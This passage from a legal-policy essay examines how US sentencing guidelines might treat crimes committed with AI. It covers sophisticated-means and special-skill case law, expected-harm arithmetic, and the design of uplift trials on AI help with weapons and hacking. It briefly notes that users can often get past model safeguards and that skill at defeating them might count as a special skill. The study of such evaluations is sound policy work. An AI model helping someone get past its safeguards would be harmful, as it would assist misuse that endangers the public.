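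The Washington Legal Foundation and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) both opposed the technology clause, but they disagreed about why sophistication should matter. The Foundation thought sophistication matters when it increases the scale of a fraud or makes the fraud harder to detect. It preferred a rule about AI, even one that would eventually become outdated, to an open-ended rule. NACDL argued that an unusual use of technology shows creativity, not greater guilt, and that the difficulty of a crime does not determine how culpable the offender is.

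The Foundation has the better case in that disagreement, at least where the complexity helps the offender reach more people or escape detection. Posner's argument about deterrence also supports the Foundation's position. NACDL's objection is much stronger where the complexity does neither, and the proposed definition would have covered those cases too. NACDL wanted Congress to create an aggravated form of each offense, so that a jury would have to find sophistication beyond a reasonable doubt. Failing that, it wanted the Commission to limit the enhancement to exceptional cases.

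### Simple crimes and dangerous tools

In fraud without AI, complexity is a fair sign of danger, because a criminal who wants to deceive more people or hide more money usually has to do more work. Ghertler had to study his targets, forge letters and find couriers. AI weakens this connection by doing much of that work. A novice with a good tool can do serious harm with a few simple steps, and an expert may build something intricate that adds little harm.

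An offender with no technical training might upload a recording of a young man's voice to a popular app and type one instruction. The app produces a message in which the young man begs his grandmother for $5,000 to get out of jail, and she sends the money to the offender's own bank account. Under the current definition, this should not count as sophisticated means, because the offender's conduct took a few minutes and hid very little. The definition concerns how the offender carried out the offense, not how the tools work, so the voice model's complexity matters no more than the telephone network's.

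A prosecutor could answer with *Jennings*, where one bank account with a misleading name was enough. Cloning a voice is arguably no simpler than opening an account, and both make something false look real. The comparison is imperfect because the owners in *Jennings* also timed many of their payments to match real ones to the supplier. Still, a judge might accept the argument, and an appeals court might well defer. If so, and assuming no other adjustments, the floor would raise this first offender from level 7 to level 12 and the recommended range from 0–6 months to 10–16 months.

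None of this depends on how much the cloned voice helped. The offender's conduct is equally simple whether the message would deceive one grandmother in fifty or one in two. Even if an ordinary call would almost certainly have failed, so that the AI made the crime far more dangerous, the argument for sophisticated means is no stronger. If the offender instead sent 500 such messages over several months and collected the money through other people's accounts, the enhancement would probably apply under the Eleventh Circuit's approach because of the repetition and concealment. The court would not have to ask whether AI had made that scale possible.

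Suppose a programmer spends months building a system of many AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some agents search for targets, others write scripts and make calls, and the rest move the money through accounts in the names of invented companies. This is clearly sophisticated, if only because the Commission lists fictitious entities as an example. It would still be sophisticated if the agents performed so badly that the programmer could have stolen more by calling victims personally. The system might also be very dangerous, since it could call thousands of people at once, but showing that it was complex would not prove this.

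The two cases are harder to tell apart when a novice can buy the whole system. Suppose someone tells a ready-made agent to collect money from a list of people and make it hard to trace, and the agent sets up invented companies on its own. The scheme is sophisticated even though the defendant wrote only one sentence. The ruling against Cacho Medina helps the prosecution because it held her responsible for complex conduct that she caused by instructing others. However, she was leading a scheme carried out by people, and the 2015 amendment requires that the defendant intentionally caused the sophisticated conduct. A defendant who never knew about the companies could argue that the agent chose the sophisticated means. The best evidence would be the defendant's instructions and anything the agent reported back.

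## How courts decide that an offender used a special skill

The special-skill adjustment in §3B1.3 of the guidelines adds two levels if the defendant used a special skill and the skill "significantly facilitated" committing or hiding the crime. A judge therefore has to decide what effect the skill had, whereas a judge can find sophisticated means without deciding what the complexity achieved. "Significantly facilitated" is close to Monaco's "significantly more dangerous", and the adjustment might at first seem to suit a novice who gets a chatbot to do a chemist's work.

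According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Computer Crimes* (2025), the prosecution must prove that the adjustment applies by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the facts supporting it are more likely true than not. A special skill is one that the general public lacks and that usually takes substantial education, training or a license. The Commission's examples are pilots, lawyers, doctors, accountants, chemists and demolition experts.

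The increase applies only if the offender had a special skill and that skill significantly facilitated the offense. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Liang* describes a card cheat whose eyesight was so good that he could peek at the cards. His eyesight must have helped him cheat, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the increase because good eyesight is not a special skill. The Fifth Circuit rejected the increase for Simpson, who had a real estate license, because the skills Simpson used in a series of property sales had not significantly facilitated the offense.

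### How much the skill has to help

Much of the case law goes back to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Young* (1991). Jerome Young had mixed cyanide with other chemicals to make the drug PCP. The trial judge raised his offense level by two because the process is complex and most people do not know how to do it. Judge Wald reversed because there was no evidence that Young knew any chemistry beyond the recipe for PCP. If knowing the recipe were enough, everyone who made the drug would get the increase. Wald required the defendant to have already had a legitimate skill that went beyond the ability to commit the crime.

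Wald also consulted a dictionary, which defined "facilitate" as "to make easier". She inferred that the Commission had in mind a person who could commit the crime anyway and used the skill to make it easier. On this reading, the prosecution does not have to prove that the crime would have failed without the skill. The Ninth Circuit turned this idea into a test in *United States v. Mainard* (1993), a case about a methamphetamine cook, by requiring that the skill have made the crime "significantly easier" to commit or conceal. The Sixth Circuit applied the same test to an emergency-room nurse in *United States v. Wilson* (2003).

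Courts can also find that an offender used a special skill when the skill made the crime more likely to succeed. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Fritzson* (1992), an accountant had claimed tax refunds with false wage forms and then filed false company payroll returns to support the claims. The court reasoned that each step had made the fraud more likely to succeed, and that the average person would not have known how and when to file the forms. An uplift trial estimates this kind of change, but the judges inferred it from how the fraud worked, without comparing accountants' success rates with other people's.

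In practice, a skill "significantly facilitated" a crime if it gave the offender a real advantage, whether it was essential to the crime or only made it a good deal easier. Taken literally, Wald's definition covers a skill that makes a crime easier for someone who could already commit it, but seems to leave out a skill that makes the crime possible in the first place. Later courts have not read it so narrowly. The Ninth Circuit has held that a hacker's skills "facilitated" his crimes by enabling him to break into computer systems.

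### Hackers, counterfeiters and copied websites

The hacker, Justin Petersen, had no formal training in computers. He broke into credit agencies' systems for the information he needed to order fraudulent credit cards. He also took control of a radio station's telephone lines to win a $10,000 call-in prize. Later, as a fugitive, he phoned in two bomb threats to a finance company and transferred $150,000 from the company while its building was empty.

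In *United States v. Petersen* (1996), the Ninth Circuit upheld the increase. Judge Fletcher noted that special skills "usually" require training, so self-taught experts can qualify, and compared Petersen's abilities with those of pilots and chemists. She found it harder to decide whether hacking was a legitimate skill. But Petersen had used his computer skills in a job at a private investigation agency and had advised companies on how to keep other hackers out. In a footnote, the court warned judges to be careful in such cases, because only "particularly sophisticated" computer skills compare with the Commission's examples.

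Four years later, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Godman* (2000) relied on that footnote to reject the increase for a counterfeiter. Godman had scanned a genuine banknote, adjusted the colors and serial numbers in PageMaker, a commercial page-layout program, and printed the result on an inkjet printer. He had learned the program in a week with a friend's help and had used it to make a catalog for his father's auto parts business. The trial judge thought that the notes were fairly good and that most people could not have made them.

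The appeals court accepted that the public lacked Godman's skill, but thought the trial judge had given this too much weight. It considered how hard the skill was to acquire more important. Most people of average ability could buy the same program, experiment with it briefly and follow the same simple steps.

Counterfeiting once depended more on a printer's skill. In a 1990 case that Wald's opinion in *Young* cites with approval, the Second Circuit upheld the increase for a counterfeiter with a printer's expertise. By the time of Godman's appeal, office software could do enough of the printer's work to produce notes that the Secret Service rated "fair". Godman had spent two of his counterfeit notes, but he did not get the increase that a printer might have received for the same crime, because the software had made the printer's skill unnecessary.

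The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lee* (2002) reached a similar result for web design. Kent Lee, who owned a video rental store in Honolulu, copied the Honolulu Marathon's website and added an entry form in Japanese that asked for credit card details. The designer of the real site testified that Lee could have copied most of it with Microsoft's FrontPage program and the book *FrontPage 98 for Dummies*. But the copy lacked the line of code that FrontPage normally adds, so he may have used a more difficult method. Writing the entry form's script from scratch would have taken expertise, but Lee could have downloaded a script and modified it.

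The trial judge did not decide which method Lee had used. Judge Kleinfeld held that this made no difference, because Lee was far less skilled than Petersen either way. Kleinfeld held that a special skill must be one that the public lacks and that usually takes substantial education, training or licensing. Otherwise, he said, almost every occupation would count. The two-level increase had raised Lee's sentencing range from 6–12 months to 10–16 months and ruled out a sentence without imprisonment.

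In *United States v. Prochner* (2005), the First Circuit declined to be as strict about what counts as a special skill as the courts in *Godman* and *Lee*. Canadian border officers had caught Kenneth Prochner with a list of stolen credit card numbers. In a written statement, he explained how he took numbers from online stores' order logs and checked that the cards still worked, and how a person could rewrite the stores' scripts. On appeal, he argued that no evidence showed he had ever studied computers. The court replied that a judge could infer from his skill that he had taught himself. Prochner also claimed that even a novice could collect hundreds of card numbers in under two hours, but the court did not think this would help him even if it were true. It compared his own knowledge with the general public's.

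The difference between these approaches matters more as tools improve. A skill stops being special under *Godman* once ordinary people can get the same result with software they can buy, but under *Prochner* an expert's knowledge can remain special even when other people no longer need it to get that result.

A skill can qualify under the stricter approach even if the defendant learned it from public sources. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Reichert* (2014), a truck driver had used trial and error, how-to books and the internet to teach himself to modify game consoles so they could play pirated games. The court upheld the increase because he had practiced for almost five years and because people who had failed to modify their own consoles paid him for help. Few people could easily have matched his skill, even though the instructions were publicly available.

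The newest special-skill ruling in the Commission's primer comes from the Fifth Circuit (2019). Michael Lord had planned to sell homemade Xanax pills on the darknet, a part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities. His partner testified that Lord handled the encryption and other technical work. Lord argued that anyone of average ability could get onto the darknet after "a simple Google search". The court rejected the special-skill increase, noting that he had no computer qualifications and had never worked in a related field. But a footnote limited the ruling to its facts and warned against applying it routinely whenever a criminal uses internet searches. The defense would probably cite this ruling in a case about a chatbot, and prosecutors would probably respond by pointing to the footnote.

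### Expertise borrowed from a model

Suppose someone who cannot program asks an AI model for software that breaks into a company's network, and the software works. The defendant has no training and learned little from the model, so there is no special skill under *Godman* or *Lee*. The result should be the same under *Prochner*, because the First Circuit looks at what the defendant knows, and here the knowledge is in the model. *Lee* also offers some support for not treating borrowed expertise as the defendant's own skill. The trial judge had not determined whether an expert helped Lee with his script, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the increase without resolving that question.

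The prosecution may still argue that such good software must be the work of a skilled person. *Prochner* allows that inference, and it was a sensible one when people had to write their own programs. An uplift trial could help the defense to answer it. If novices with the same model often produce equally good software, the software says little about the defendant's skill. (A detailed explanation like the one Prochner gave to the police would be much better evidence.)

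So a large uplift can weaken the case for this enhancement. Imagine a trial in which novices and experts attempt the same hacking task, some with AI and some without, and achieve these invented success rates:

| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Experts | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Advantage of experts | 60 points | 15 points | |

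The 50-point uplift is good evidence that the model makes novices more dangerous. It is also evidence that much of the skill is no longer special in the *Godman* sense, because ordinary people with the model do almost as well as unaided experts.

The same trial could help an expert defendant who used AI. The judge has to decide whether the expert's skill significantly facilitated the crime, and in the trial the skill adds only 15 points for people who have the model, compared with 60 for people who don't. It is unclear whether 15 points is "significant", because courts have never put a number on the word. Most uplift trials would not answer the question unless they included both novices and experts, because the judge needs to know the effect of the skill, not of the AI.

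An expert might also leave all the work to the model. Appeals courts disagree about what it means to "use" a skill, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits distinguish between having a skill and using it, while the Third Circuit counts any action the defendant took part in through their skill and credentials. In the Sixth Circuit, an accountant who copies a model's false tax return without reading it has a decent argument that they didn't use their skill, but one who finds and corrects the model's mistakes is clearly using it.

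Expertise in manipulating AI may count as a special skill. A person who has spent years learning to get around models' safeguards looks a lot like Reichert, who got around the safeguards on game consoles. The skill also has a legitimate use in red-teaming, as Petersen's had in computer security. Copying a ready-made prompt from a website is closer to what Godman did.

### Greater power or betrayed training

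Courts could in theory treat a skill borrowed from an AI model as the defendant's own. A company whose network is broken into is harmed just as much whether the attacker relied on a model or on years of practice. In *Petersen*, Fletcher wrote that a greater deterrent may be needed because a special skill can help an offender victimize people more effectively, and that reasoning applies to a borrowed skill too. The wording of §3B1.3 leaves some room for this reading, because a person can arguably "use" someone else's skill, as a smuggler does by hiring a pilot.

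The other reading treats the enhancement as a punishment for people who betray their professional training, which a novice with a chatbot does not have. The guideline puts special skill alongside abuse of a position of trust, and the Ninth Circuit in *Mainard* considered this deliberate. It reasoned that society helps people acquire rare skills and trusts them to use those skills well, so a professional who turns to crime commits a further wrong. The official commentary likewise describes people who "abuse" their special skills as more culpable.

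The betrayal theory does not explain every case. Fletcher acknowledged that Petersen's knowledge had not come from a special investment by society, and the same is largely true of Reichert's. But both had expertise of their own and could have used it lawfully. Treating skill borrowed from a tool as the defendant's own is harder to reconcile with the cases, because Godman did not get the increase even though PageMaker supplied a good deal of a printer's skill.

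It would also make the enhancement very broad. AI models can do some of the work of lawyers, accountants and chemists, all of whom are on the Commission's list, so a fraudster who asked a chatbot to draft a contract might qualify. The Tenth Circuit (1998) rejected a similarly broad reading by the government, which would have covered anyone caught dealing drugs. In 2024 the Justice Department requested an enhancement that would apply whether or not using the AI took skill, which also suggests that it saw a gap in the existing one.

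If borrowed skill counted, uplift evidence would be central, because the judge would have to decide whether the model made the crime significantly easier for this defendant. Trials with novices would be directly relevant to that question. Under the betrayal reading, the prosecution instead needs evidence about the defendant's education, work and practice, such as the employment history the Fifth Circuit examined in Lord's case. Uplift studies would then mainly help the defense, as evidence that someone without the skill could have committed the same crime.

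## What "significantly more dangerous" would have to measure

Judges can find that an offender used sophisticated means or a special skill without deciding how dangerous the crime was, but a rule built on Monaco's phrase would force them to decide that too. Soon after her speech, the law firm BakerHostetler (2024) pointed out that the danger of a gun is clear, while it is less obvious that using AI automatically makes a crime more dangerous. To apply the phrase, a court would need a way to measure danger, something to compare the crime with, and a threshold for how large an increase counts as significant.

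### The parts of danger

The danger of a crime depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much harm it does if it succeeds, how many people it reaches, and how likely the offender is to escape detection. AI can change any one of these without changing the others.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without an AI model. Specialists then separately estimated the chance that each stage would succeed, that security forces would intercept the attacker, and that the attack would cause mass casualties. When participants used the model to revise their chemical plans, the operational side improved but the science did not, a difference that a single overall grade could have hidden.

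For a crime that takes money, the parts can be multiplied to give the expected harm, which is the average loss if the same scheme ran many times:

expected harm = people reached × chance of deceiving each one × loss per victim

Suppose a fraudster phones people and pretends to be their bank. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People called | 1,250 | 50,000 |
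| Chance that a call succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| Loss per victim | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected victims | 25 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss | $25,000 | $1,000,000 |

The AI is no more persuasive than the fraudster, so the risk ratio for each call (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 1. An uplift trial that compared single calls would find no effect. Yet the expected loss is 40 times higher, because the AI can make far more calls. Even if the AI were less persuasive than the fraudster and deceived only one person in 200, the expected loss would be $250,000, ten times the expected loss from the fraudster working alone. A trial would detect this increase only if it gave participants a fixed amount of time and counted all their successes.

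Detection matters because it limits how long a scheme runs. If the police have a 10% chance of catching a fraudster each month, the scheme lasts 10 months on average. If AI cuts that chance to 5%, the average becomes 20 months and the expected harm doubles, even though the harm per month stays the same.

Expected harm is a useful but incomplete summary. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected harm as the certain death of ten, but a judge might well see those crimes differently. Calculating expected harm also requires a common unit, and many harms have no price. In 2026 the Sentencing Commission considered a new guideline for victims' noneconomic harm, but Bishop reported that it was among the proposals left out of the final package.

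### Danger that the guidelines already punish

The guidelines would punish most of the extra danger in this example without any AI enhancement. Assume the scheme turned out as expected and the fraudster is a first offender with a base level of 7 and no other adjustments. Under the 2025 manual, a $25,000 loss adds 4 levels and a $1 million loss adds 14. Both versions of the scheme also get 2 levels for having ten or more victims, an increase that a defendant disputed before the Fourth Circuit (2025). The fraudster is therefore at level 13 without AI, with a range of 12 to 18 months, and at level 23 with AI, with a range of 46 to 57 months.

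Two more levels for using AI would raise the second range to 57 to 71 months. If the reason is that AI let the fraudster reach more people, the judge is counting the same victims twice. Another fraudster who caused the same loss with a recorded message and an automatic dialer would get the lower range. The guidelines generally allow this overlap, but an AI enhancement is hard to justify unless it accounts for something the other increases don't.

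| Part of danger | Already in the fraud guideline | Left for an AI enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Nothing direct | Failed crimes that were likely to succeed |
| Harm to each victim | Loss and substantial financial hardship | Fear, humiliation and other harm without a price |
| Number of victims | Total loss and the increase for ten or more victims | Large numbers of victims who lose little or nothing |
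| Escaping detection | Sophisticated means, if the concealment is especially complex | Concealment that is simple but works |

The existing rules on financial harm go beyond the total loss. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Primer Economic Crime Victims* (2026) lists insolvency, bankruptcy and the loss of much of a person's retirement savings among the signs of substantial hardship. An offender who uses a cloned voice to persuade a retired couple to empty their pension fund already receives extra offense levels. If the fraud also leaves the couple afraid to answer the phone, no increase in the table covers that fear, although a judge can consider it when choosing the final sentence.

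An AI enhancement could add even less to sentences for the crimes that uplift researchers study most. Under §2M6.1 of the guidelines, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons offense committed with intent to injure the United States starts at level 42, one level below the maximum. At that level, even a first offender faces 360 months to life.

### Attempts and lucky failures

Supporters of an AI enhancement can reply that loss and victim counts measure the harm that happened, but a crime can be dangerous before anyone knows its outcome. If police arrest a fraudster before the first payment, or the bank blocks the transfer, there is no loss to count even if the plan was dangerous.

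The fraud guideline partly addresses this point by defining loss as the greater of actual and intended loss. Someone who tries to steal $1 million and gets nothing still receives a 14-level increase. The Commission moved this definition from the commentary into the guideline itself in November 2024, as the Eleventh Circuit explains in *United States v. Jihad Morales* (2026).

However, intended loss depends on how much the offender wanted, not on how likely the plan was to work. Suppose two people each phone a company, pose as its chief executive and ask for $1 million. One does a bad impression that would work once in 100 tries. The other uses a cloned voice that would work half the time, and fails only because the real chief executive is standing next to the person who answers. The intended loss is the same, but the expected loss is $10,000 for the first caller and $500,000 for the second.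 An enhancement for that difference would not be double counting, and attempts like these are the strongest argument for one.

Harm can also be large when the danger was small. If someone sends one clumsy AI-written email with almost no chance of success, and the recipient wires $2 million, the sentence under the loss table is heavy. A rule about danger should not increase it. Italy's clause on aggravated consequences might still apply if the victim would have ignored the email the offender could have written without AI.

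A rule about danger would also have to specify whose knowledge counts. Someone who knew all the facts would have known that the call with the cloned voice would fail, because the chief executive was in the room. The call was dangerous only if judged by what someone unaware of that knew, such as the caller or a reasonable observer at the time. If courts judged danger with complete knowledge of the facts, defendants could argue that every failed crime was harmless.

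### Compared with what?

A rule that uses the phrase "more dangerous" has to specify a baseline. Suppose a person who cannot program uses a current AI model to break into a small company's network, and such an attempt has a 40% chance of success. The table compares this crime with five alternatives, again with invented numbers. The risk difference is the success rate with the model minus the success rate in the alternative.

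| Baseline | Chance of success | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 0% | No finite value | +40 points |
| Internet search | 8% | 5 | +32 points |
| An older model that anyone can download | 25% | 1.6 | +15 points |
| A skilled human accomplice | 60% | 0.7 | −20 points |
| The typical offender today, who usually has AI too | 37% | 1.1 | +3 points |

The defendant did the same thing in every row, but the AI made the crime possible in one, made it slightly more likely to succeed in another, and was a poor substitute for a human hacker in a third.

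The comparison with no digital tools is the easiest to dismiss. Nobody can break into a network remotely without a computer, so this comparison would make any computer infinitely dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues do treat the ratio as infinite when the baseline is zero, as a warning that a model has given someone a new capability, but that warning is more informative when the baseline includes the ordinary tools the person would really have. BakerHostetler's worry about routine technology applies here too, because sentences could become unfairly harsh if courts lengthened them for every crime that technology made more dangerous.

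Internet search is a better baseline than an older model if the aim is to punish what this defendant's use of AI added, because a beginner without AI would probably have started with a search. Comparison with an older model measures what the newest model added. That helps a company decide whether to release the new model, but it helps a court much less if the rule is about AI in general, since the older model is also AI. A defendant might still argue that the law should not blame them for choosing the newer product when a free one would have given them most of the same help.

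A human accomplice can increase one part of a crime's danger while reducing another. A hired hacker is more likely to succeed, but may refuse, demand a share or go to the police, as a worker did in Posner's overtime case. Using AI removes that witness, although the company that runs the model may keep records. If AI lowers the chance of success but makes arrest much less likely, it could still make the crime more dangerous overall.

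The last baseline, the typical offender, changes as AI spreads. Assume the same success rates as before, 8% with internet search and 40% with AI. When one offender in ten uses AI, the average success rate is 11.2%, so a defendant who used AI is 3.6 times as likely to succeed as the typical offender. When nine in ten use it, the average is 36.8% and the same defendant is only about 1.1 times as likely to succeed. Meanwhile, successful break-ins per 1,000 attempts rise from 112 to 368. A court that compared each defendant with the typical offender would therefore find less extra danger as AI spread, even though the danger to the public had more than tripled.

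AI developers avoid this by fixing the baseline in the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles its riskiest models, measures help with biological and chemical weapons "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

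A fixed-date baseline suits a developer that wants to know how much AI has raised total risk. In sentencing, it would eventually have the opposite fault from the typical-offender baseline, because the enhancement would apply to nearly everyone. By 2035, almost any competent use of a computer might look dangerous compared with 2021. Experiments cannot show which baseline is right, because the choice depends on whether the enhancement is meant to punish what the defendant added, single out unusually dangerous offenders, or respond to a general rise in risk. If Congress or the Commission does not choose a baseline, the expert witness who designed the study will in effect choose one for the court.

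### Three meanings of "significant"

In a research paper, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that large. A statistically significant difference can still be small. Suppose researchers make 50,000 mock scam calls with a cloned voice and 50,000 with an ordinary one, and the success rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 1,000 such trials, so the result is statistically significant, but most people would not call the fraud significantly more dangerous.

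A small trial can miss a large effect. If 4 of 10 people succeed with AI and 1 of 10 without it, the success rate has quadrupled, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten if AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating such a result as evidence of safety. They recommend separately testing whether the effect falls within limits that the researchers set beforehand. A defendant who wanted to prove that the AI added almost nothing would need evidence from that kind of test too.

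Researchers therefore sometimes also require a minimum effect size, but they disagree about how to express it. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. If AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 9%, the change meets the fivefold standard but falls short of 10 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 65% is 15 points, but the chance of success is only 1.3 times what it was.

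AI developers use "significant" in their policies to define when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for existing types of chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI applies its "High" rating to capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". For biological and chemical weapons, that means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

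These thresholds are far too high for most criminal cases. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Hong Kong deepfake fraud took about $25 million, which is 1/4,000 of even $100 billion. Fraud is also outside the three areas the framework tracks most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A voice-cloning model could make fraud ten times as successful without coming near any of OpenAI's thresholds.

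A model can also be above a threshold and add little or nothing to the danger of a particular crime. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest rating. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the rating does not require comparing people who have the model with people who don't. If someone uses Astra to correct the spelling in a scam email, the fraud is hardly more dangerous, even though the model is rated Critical.

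The August announcement also shows that a developer and a court treat doubt differently. OpenAI tightened its security because it could not rule the danger out. A prosecutor who showed only that extra danger could not be ruled out would not have proved it more likely than not.

The thresholds change too often to serve as legal definitions. Anthropic (2026) issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. The fourth revised the threshold for novel weapons. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A sentencing rule tied to these documents would let private companies change the meaning of a federal enhancement.

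In sentencing, "significant" has to mean enough extra danger to justify extra months in prison. The case law on skills that "significantly facilitated" a crime contains no numerical threshold. The loss table is a rough guide because it shows how much more harm the Commission usually requires for a two-level increase. In the 2025 manual, the loss threshold for each two-level increase is about 1.6 to 2.7 times the previous one. Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment* describes the 2026 change as the first adjustment to the table's dollar thresholds in more than a decade.

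If courts borrowed this scale, AI would have to roughly double the expected harm to justify a two-level increase. The network intruder would qualify easily compared with someone using internet search, barely compared with someone using the older model, and not at all compared with today's typical offender. The guidelines do not prescribe this method, and it works best for crimes measured in money. In a plot to kill hundreds of people, a judge could reasonably consider it important that AI raised the chance of success from 2% to 3%, even though a trial would need thousands of participants to detect that increase reliably.

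## How an uplift trial produces its estimate and where it can go wrong

Suppose Congress wrote a rule for crimes that AI made at least twice as dangerous as the same crime with internet search. A prosecutor could then look for an uplift trial that compared AI with internet search. The weight its result deserved would depend on decisions the researchers made long before the case, such as whom they recruited and how they kept the comparison group from using AI.

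For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and asked what tends to go wrong. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, seven of them about misuse. Paskov and colleagues sorted the answers into nine problems and matched each to the kind of mistake it causes. A study may measure the wrong thing, something other than AI may have produced the difference it found, or the result may not hold for other people and settings. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the survey provides little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

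*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* addresses many of these problems with 33 guidelines adapted from fields such as medicine, psychology and economics. They cover a study from initial planning to data sharing. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether they improve AI studies.

### Participants

Researchers cannot recruit people who are planning the crime, so they use students, professionals or members of the public. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that illustrates most of the steps in an uplift study. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of a kind that others could misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques.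 Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for an hourly wage and a bonus.

A real offender has different reasons to persist or give up than a trial participant. Someone set on revenge may keep trying for a year, while a student in a trial may lose interest after the third failure. This difference could bias the estimate in either direction, because persistence helps people both with and without AI. A determined offender might work through the textbooks that a bored student skips, in which case AI would add less than the trial suggests. But the offender might also keep working until they overcame the model's mistakes, in which case AI would add more.

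Gupta and colleagues tried to supply a motive by giving each participant a page about an imaginary attacker's life and grievances, along with a fixed budget, and asking for a plan from that person's point of view. This probably makes the plans more realistic, but participants playing a role still don't fear arrest. The researchers also had to invite more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, partly because they set minimum and maximum levels of scientific education for most of the fields they tested.

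Participants' skill with AI also affects how much uplift a trial finds. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course in using AI before assigning them to groups. This was sensible because training only the AI group would have mixed the effect of the training with the effect of the model. The guidelines also recommend measuring participants' experience with AI beforehand and balancing it between the groups.

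### The model and its safeguards

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model can change during the study, because the company can update it without telling anyone. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. Paskov and colleagues rated this as the only one of their nine problems that is specific to AI language models. If an update reaches some participants before others, the researchers can no longer say what they tested. If it reaches everyone at once, the groups can still be compared, but the result describes a service that changed during the study.

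Researchers sometimes change the available models during a trial on purpose. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models as the companies released them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, added one about halfway through their study to imitate real-world conditions, and 11% of participants used it. This makes a study more realistic, but no one can then attribute its result to one model. If a defendant used a single chatbot, such a study would give the prosecutor evidence only about a changing set of models.

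Safeguards can make a larger difference, because most public models have filters that block some dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues used models without these filters, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what a model could contribute once its safeguards fail. A defendant who used the ordinary public version may have received much less help, so such a trial may overstate what AI added to the crime.

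Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release, found material uplift for one of four types of weapon, and added safeguards. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. The earlier result therefore describes a version of the model that the public could not use.

The overstatement is smaller if the defendant got around the filters or downloaded a model that had none. Filters may also fail without much effort from the user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. The defendant's chat log, if it exists, is a much better guide than any uplift trial to how far the filters limited the defendant, because it records what the model refused.

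### The comparison group

Most trials compare AI with internet search, but search engines now place AI-written answers above the links. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers, and every chatbot they knew of, on the laptops they provided and on the laboratory's network. Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to use a search setting that omits the AI answers. Both trials measured uplift over an internet without AI, which fewer and fewer people use. If the legal baseline is today's search, such trials will tend to overstate what a chatbot adds.

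Participants in the comparison group may also secretly use AI, which makes uplift look smaller than it is. A patient in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere, as one interviewee pointed out, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, so AI triples the chance of success. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and AI appears only to double the chance of success.

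In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' comparison group admitted occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but argued that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they earned the same hourly wage regardless of score. However, a flat wage also gives participants less reason to try hard. A bonus for success would make them try harder, as an offender would, but it would also tempt the comparison group to use AI.

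Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and there is no convincing placebo for one. People who expect AI to help may work harder, while those without it may feel they got the worse assignment. The guidelines recommend giving both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for one of them. This removes differences in design but not in what participants expect.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time by themselves and 35% of the time with AI, while the AI alone succeeds 50% of the time. The uplift is 3.5 times, but the AI does worse with people than it does alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the beginners using them. A trial with only two groups can't distinguish a weak model from a strong one used badly, and a defendant who let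 the model do everything might have gained more than the average participant. The third condition is harder to arrange for laboratory work, because a chatbot can't carry out the physical steps.

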